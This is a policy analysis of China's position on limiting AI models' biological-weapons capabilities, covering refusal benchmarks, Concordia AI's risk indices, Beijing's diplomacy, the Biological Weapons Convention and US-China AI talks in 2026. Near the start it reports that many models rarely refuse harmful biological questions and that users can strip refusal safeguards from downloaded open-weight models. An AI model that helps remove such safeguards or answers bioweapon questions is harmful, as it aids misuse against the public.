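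Safeguards had not kept up. On one benchmark of harmful biological questions, only 40 percent of the models refused more than four-fifths of the questions. On another, only 15 percent did, and 35 percent refused fewer than one-fifth. The biological risk index rose steeply for Tencent's Hunyuan models. It rose early and then fell for models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and MiniMax, and stayed low throughout for OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models.

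These figures probably understate the risk from open-weight models, because the index counts refusals as a safeguard and users can remove that safeguard after downloading a model. The capability score is the better guide for those models.

The 2025 figures are also old for this field. In May 2026 Concordia AI announced that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated. On August 12, less than a month after launching version 2.0 of the platform, it announced that risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a "key threshold". The headline does not specify the area of risk, so it is weak evidence that any model crossed a biological threshold. The threshold is also Concordia AI's own, and companies are not obliged to act when a model crosses it.

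### How independent and how influential are these scientists?

The same few people are behind several of these statements. Yao signed all five IDAIS statements, Zeng signed three, and both signed the NTI statement. Tse signed the Shanghai and NTI statements, runs Concordia AI, and is the first named contributor to the open-weight framework. Of the four Chinese signatories of the NTI statement named here, only Weiwen Zhang is affiliated with a biosafety institution, and NTI notes that affiliations do not imply institutional endorsement. The statements are therefore mostly evidence of what a group of computer scientists and governance specialists think, though Chinese biologists may share their views.

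Concordia AI's reports need particular care because it takes part in the field it covers. It helped write the Shanghai framework and monitors the companies that such frameworks are meant to guide, and many foreign readers learn about Chinese AI safety from its English-language reports. The open-weight framework, whose contributors included Z.ai staff, presents Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.3 as an example of good practice. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI gave feedback on that framework and is also listed in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which the framework cites as a statement of scientific consensus. These ties do not make the measurements wrong, and Concordia AI is unlikely to have been trying to flatter Chinese industry, since it reported that American models had the lowest risk and that one of Tencent's model families was getting worse. Other laboratories should still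 repeat the tests before anyone relies on them for an international threshold.

These scientists do, however, have unusual access to the state. They met senior officials after both the Beijing and Shanghai meetings. Two staff members of CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, signed the Shanghai statement, including Wei Kai, who directs its AI institute. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* reports that in the same month, the head of a major state-affiliated think tank warned of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse at China's main AI conference. CnAISDA, China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, hosted the session.

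The scientists' access to policymakers is easier to document than their influence on them. According to Concordia AI's survey, Premier Li Qiang spoke about red lines for AI at Davos in January 2024, two months before the scientists adopted theirs in Beijing, so they may have been adding detail to an idea the leadership already liked. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025) found that CnAISDA brought together leading experts but faced obstacles in turning its ambition into influence.

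Officials have adopted some of the scientists' vocabulary, and TC260 now wants to study guidelines for catastrophic risks. Its guidance does not include the international audits and market penalties proposed in March 2024. Some Chinese academics are still at the earlier step of finding out where countries agree. In January 2026, Peking University launched a project to build global consensus on AI guardrails. Wang Dong, one of its leaders, said that countries still differed markedly over how to assess the risks and where to set boundaries for the technology (Zhang, 2026, *Global research project on AI guardrails launched in Beijing*).

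## What has Beijing said and signed internationally?

The Chinese government has been less explicit about AI and biology abroad than at home. TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, named biological weapons as a danger in 2024, but the Foreign Ministry did not mention them when a journalist asked about them two years later. Beijing has also campaigned for years to make the Biological Weapons Convention verifiable, which is easy to mistake for support for limits on AI models.

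### The 2023 initiative and its successors

China's AI diplomacy starts from the Foreign Ministry's *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). In it, China asks countries to work together against the misuse of AI by terrorists, extremists and transnational criminal groups. That would cover a terrorist using AI to build a biological weapon, but the text does not mention biology. China does not propose a treaty in the document, but it wants norms and standards "based on broad consensus" and supports UN discussions about an international institution to govern AI.

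Other parts of the initiative would make a capability threshold harder to agree on. China wants every country to have an equal right to develop and use AI, and AI technologies to be publicly available on open-source terms. A rule against publishing the weights of a biologically dangerous model would need an exception to the open-source demand, and the initiative contains none. The demand for equal rights is easier to reconcile with limits, as long as they apply to every country and the leading AI powers do not write them for the rest.

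The Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 proposed more practical arrangements. According to Concordia AI, its 13 proposals included sharing information about threats, tracing systems to prevent misuse, and building shared platforms for safety tests that countries would mutually recognize. The shared tests matter most for a red line, because two governments that accepted each other's results would have taken a first step toward verification. However, the plan was published in the name of China's main AI conference, not directly by the central government, and no public body is responsible for carrying it out.

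At the same conference, Premier Li Qiang proposed the body now named the World AI Cooperation Organization. Its stated goals were to deepen cooperation on innovation, help poorer countries catch up and coordinate governance. The early plans did not mention inspections or limits on models.

In November 2023, China also signed the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries and the European Union expressed particular concern about the risks of advanced AI in cybersecurity and biotechnology. The declaration promises cooperation but sets no limits. In May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the EU issued a statement in Seoul that came closer to setting a threshold. They recognized that a model able to give non-state actors meaningful help with chemical or biological weapons could pose severe risks, and they agreed to work on thresholds for such risks. China did not sign, but this is only weak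 evidence that it opposes thresholds, because a government may stay out of a text for reasons unrelated to its content, such as who drafted it. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) notes that Zhipu, now Z.ai, was the only Chinese firm among the original signatories of the Seoul summit's voluntary safety pledges for companies.

### The arms control white paper

In November 2025 the Chinese government published its first general white paper on arms control in twenty years. Jamestown Foundation's *The PRC's Expanding Arms Control Agenda* calls the white paper's full chapter on "emerging fields", including AI, its most striking change. The government wants the UN to play a central role in setting rules for these fields and developing countries to have more say, according to China Daily (2025).

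The white paper warns that the combination of AI and dual-use chemicals is a growing security concern. *AI Safety in China*, Concordia AI's newsletter, found that this was apparently the first time the central government had directly published a policy document highlighting that risk, and that the nuclear, biological and cyber sections did not mention AI-driven risks. In the biological section of the English text carried by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the government warns that new biotechnologies face greater risks of misuse and abuse, but does not connect this to AI.

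Concordia AI cautions against reading too much into the omission. Chinese government bodies have mentioned AI-driven biological risks elsewhere, and Beijing may simply have wanted to use the white paper to advertise a workshop on AI and chemical safety that China had recently hosted with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The BWC has no comparable organization to hold such an event with. Another workshop followed in Hangzhou in September 2026, with nearly 50 participants from 31 countries. Xie Yuansheng, a vice minister of industry, offered there to help develop AI "public goods" for the prohibition of chemical weapons, according to Xinhua's *China to promote int'l cooperation in creating AI public goods* (2026). Xie acknowledged that AI also brought challenges, but his offer was mainly about using AI to enforce a treaty.

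In the same month as the white paper, a report by about 40 Chinese and foreign experts, co-led by Zeng Yi, made a bolder proposal at the World Internet Conference. It called for joint restrictions on AI in sensitive chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) fields, and proposed international emergency procedures that could include halting a model's deployment. The CAC organizes the conference, but hosting the proposal does not amount to adopting it. Concordia AI thought the report might influence the CAC, but noted that the official accounts of the conference's main sessions did not address AI safety.

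### China's record on the Biological Weapons Convention

China has long called for a way to verify compliance with the BWC. It took part in negotiations on a verification protocol, which collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft. In 2021 a Chinese official accused the United States of having "single-handedly blocked" the resumption of talks for twenty years, China Daily reported. In October 2024 China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs called verification "the most effective means to address compliance concerns" and said that China had submitted a working paper on it. In the 2025 white paper, China again advocates a legally binding protocol with an effective verification mechanism, and supports a dedicated global agency for biological arms control and biosecurity.

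The white paper also promotes the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines, which Chinese scientists developed with foreign colleagues in 2021 as a basis for codes of conduct. The InterAcademy Partnership, a global network of science academies, has endorsed them. The guidelines are voluntary and written for scientists, so a company training a chatbot would not be their usual audience.

None of this implies that China wants limits on AI models. Even a verified BWC would leave them unrestricted, and China adopted its position on the BWC long before anyone worried about chatbots. BWC inspections would also burden laboratories and biotechnology plants in every member state, while a capability threshold for AI would burden the few companies that build the most advanced models, several of which are Chinese.

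China also risked little by demanding verification while Washington opposed it. That changed somewhat in September 2025, when President Trump proposed using AI to verify compliance with the BWC. Carnegie Endowment (2025) contrasted this with decades of tepid American statements and saw a chance to strengthen the treaty. In October, Beijing still encouraged the BWC working group to agree on measures, "including possible legally binding ones", and the next month China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs repeated the call for a binding protocol. This is evidence that China means what it says about the BWC, but only modest evidence, because Trump had not offered to negotiate the protocol China wants and his proposal would use AI to help inspectors without limiting AI itself.

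China's conduct under other treaties gives a better idea of when it accepts inspection. It says in the white paper that it has received more OPCW inspections than any other member of the chemical weapons treaty. On nuclear weapons, however, it argues that states should decide on transparency voluntarily, according to their own circumstances, and that the countries with the largest arsenals should make verified, legally binding cuts first. China accepts intrusive checks on an ordinary industry under rules that apply to everyone, but resists them where it is behind a rival in a strategic competition. Beijing probably sees advanced AI as more like the nuclear case. If so, it would ask the United States to accept limits first.

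### The Foreign Ministry's answer of September 15, 2026

The Foreign Ministry had an opportunity to state a position on AI and biology in September 2026, after Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for a coordinated slowdown in frontier AI and describing the race as between democratic and authoritarian regimes. On September 14, ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper global governance (Lim, 2026, *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*).

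The next day, Bloomberg asked Guo to expand on that response and asked how China assessed risks such as the use of AI to make biological weapons, according to Beijing Daily. In the full answer published by Yicai, Guo said that the faster AI developed, the more promptly governments had to improve their measures against loss of control. He said China took all of AI's risks very seriously and worked to prevent abuse, citing the new edition of TC260's framework as an example. He added that individual countries or companies could hardly produce an effective solution by themselves, so all countries should take part in building a global framework, with the UN as the main channel.

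Guo did not mention biological weapons in the answer. Guo neither accepted nor rejected the question's premise, and did not say how likely or serious the danger was. Bloomberg asked after the press conference had ended, so the ministry probably had time to prepare its reply, which makes it less likely that it left out biological weapons by oversight. But the question was also about Amodei, and the ministry may not have wanted to seem to endorse an American executive's warning.

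Guo offered only voluntary guidance at home and a general wish for international cooperation. A "global governance framework" could one day include a binding biological limit, but Guo did not ask for one. Guo also dismissed solutions by individual countries or companies, which works against the limits that would be quickest to introduce, such as a threshold agreed among the few leading developers.

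### The talks with Washington

A few days later, China began to negotiate on AI with the United States, outside the UN. On September 20 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in New York. The Americans kept chip export controls out of the proposal, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). On September 24 the Chinese Commerce Ministry announced that the two sides had held their first dialogue on AI within their existing trade talks, Yicai reported.

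Trade talks are poorly suited to addressing biological risk. The white paper puts the Foreign Ministry at the center of China's work on the BWC, together with the defense, science, public security, agriculture and health authorities. Trade negotiators do not normally have that expertise, so someone would have to make a deliberate effort to put biological risk on their agenda.

Xi and Trump met in Washington later that week. Both governments then announced the incident channel and a continuing dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next meeting due in November. ABC News described the Chinese statement as one page long, with few details. The published terms do not mention biological weapons, and neither side agreed to slow development. Lee reports that before the talks Trump wrote of AI, "I want to leave it exactly where it is", and added that this was China's position too. During the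 visit Xi called for joint efforts to prevent the misuse of AI and to keep it under human control. The two positions are compatible, because a government can do both without restricting what its companies build.

Expectations for November were somewhat higher. On November 10 Bessent said that the two sides would share methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A biological threshold would have to start with testing before release, but exchanging methods does not commit either side to a threshold. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (ChinaTechNews.com Staff, 2026) also notes that Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

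The leaders met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and repeated that AI must stay under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) describes an agreement on minimum guardrails, but Xinhua's account does not use that phrase, and no text defining the guardrails appears to be public. The clearest reported result was the agreement on human involvement in military decisions, which does not cover terrorists' use of chatbots. The day after the summit, Bessent told CNBC that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it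 was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne.

Neither government appears to have announced a separate November session of the AI dialogue. In a November 24 Caixin article, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, Abiri (2026) suggested that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. The Caixin page still described the session as due that month. The summit may have replaced it, since Bessent had said beforehand that the summit would advance the dialogue. Xi and Trump were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

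### Three readings of Beijing's intentions

Chinese officials do not appear to have proposed a binding limit on any AI model's biological capabilities. On the most hopeful reading, Beijing would accept such limits if someone negotiated them seriously. China's acceptance of chemical inspections and its support for a BWC protocol show that it has no general objection to binding, verified treaties. Some Chinese academics also see the lack of such a treaty as a problem. Xiao Xi, dean of international affairs at Jilin University, complained in a 2025 essay that AI had "no specialized binding treaty" and that the BWC still lacked legally binding verification. But Lee argues that the people in China who worry about extreme AI risks have far less power than the security and industrial bureaucracies, whose priorities are political control and rapid adoption.

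A second reading, which best fits Beijing's statements, is that it would accept limits only through the UN and as an equal. Beijing has demanded a central UN role in the 2023 initiative, the white paper and Guo's answer, and Lim concludes that it wants an equal seat when countries set AI standards. The bilateral talks show that China will make political commitments outside the UN, though it may be stricter about legal ones. This reading is better at explaining where China wants to negotiate than what it would agree to. A UN agreement reached by consensus could easily be too vague to restrict any model.

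The most skeptical reading is that Beijing gives up nothing by using this language while Washington refuses to regulate, because Xi can call for human control knowing that Trump will not respond with a draft treaty. Guo's reaction to Amodei gives this reading some support, since China attacked a call for restraint that it could have welcomed. But the reaction was a poor test, because Amodei does not speak for the American government and few governments would welcome a proposal that cast them as the authoritarian side in a race. A fair test would be an American offer of equal limits on both countries' models, which Washington has not made.

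James Lewis thinks such an offer would be unrealistic. In *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* (Lewis, 2026), he argues that arms control requires countries to share a sense of danger, as they did after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and to agree that the danger requires action. He finds China unwilling to discuss AI's risks seriously and apparently confident that it can manage them without pausing development. He also warns that China might negotiate in order to slow the United States, since in past talks on conventional weapons it proposed thresholds that covered American weapons but not its own. He wants few participants, because each additional one makes agreement harder, and thinks the UN is the wrong place to start. If he is right about the UN and the second reading is right about Beijing, China prefers the forum least likely to produce a usable limit.

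Lewis also doubts that AI changes the danger much. He argues that biological weapons are unpredictable and may infect the attacker, and that AI does not remove these reasons for not using them. He writes that nobody has used such weapons apart from attacks on a salad bar and a subway car. He overlooks Japan's use of plague against Chinese cities during the Second World War, which gives China its own reasons to take the threat seriously. His argument is also weaker for terrorists than for states, because some terrorists would accept the risk of infecting themselves.

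Nathan Paxton gives the best reply to Lewis in NTI's *Trump-Xi Summit* (2026), and it does not depend on a quick treaty. He agrees that biological weapons are unpredictable and that a state's intentions are hard to read, but he draws the opposite conclusion about talks. He argues that if the United States pursues superiority in AI and shuts China out, China may start to suspect American intentions in biology as well, and each side's defensive work could then look like preparation for an attack. Talks could reduce that suspicion even if they produced no limit. He also cites Anthropic's September 2026 report of misuse that could support the development of biological weapons, the first such cases the company had documented. Such evidence could help create the shared sense of danger that Lewis considers necessary, if Chinese officials believe it.
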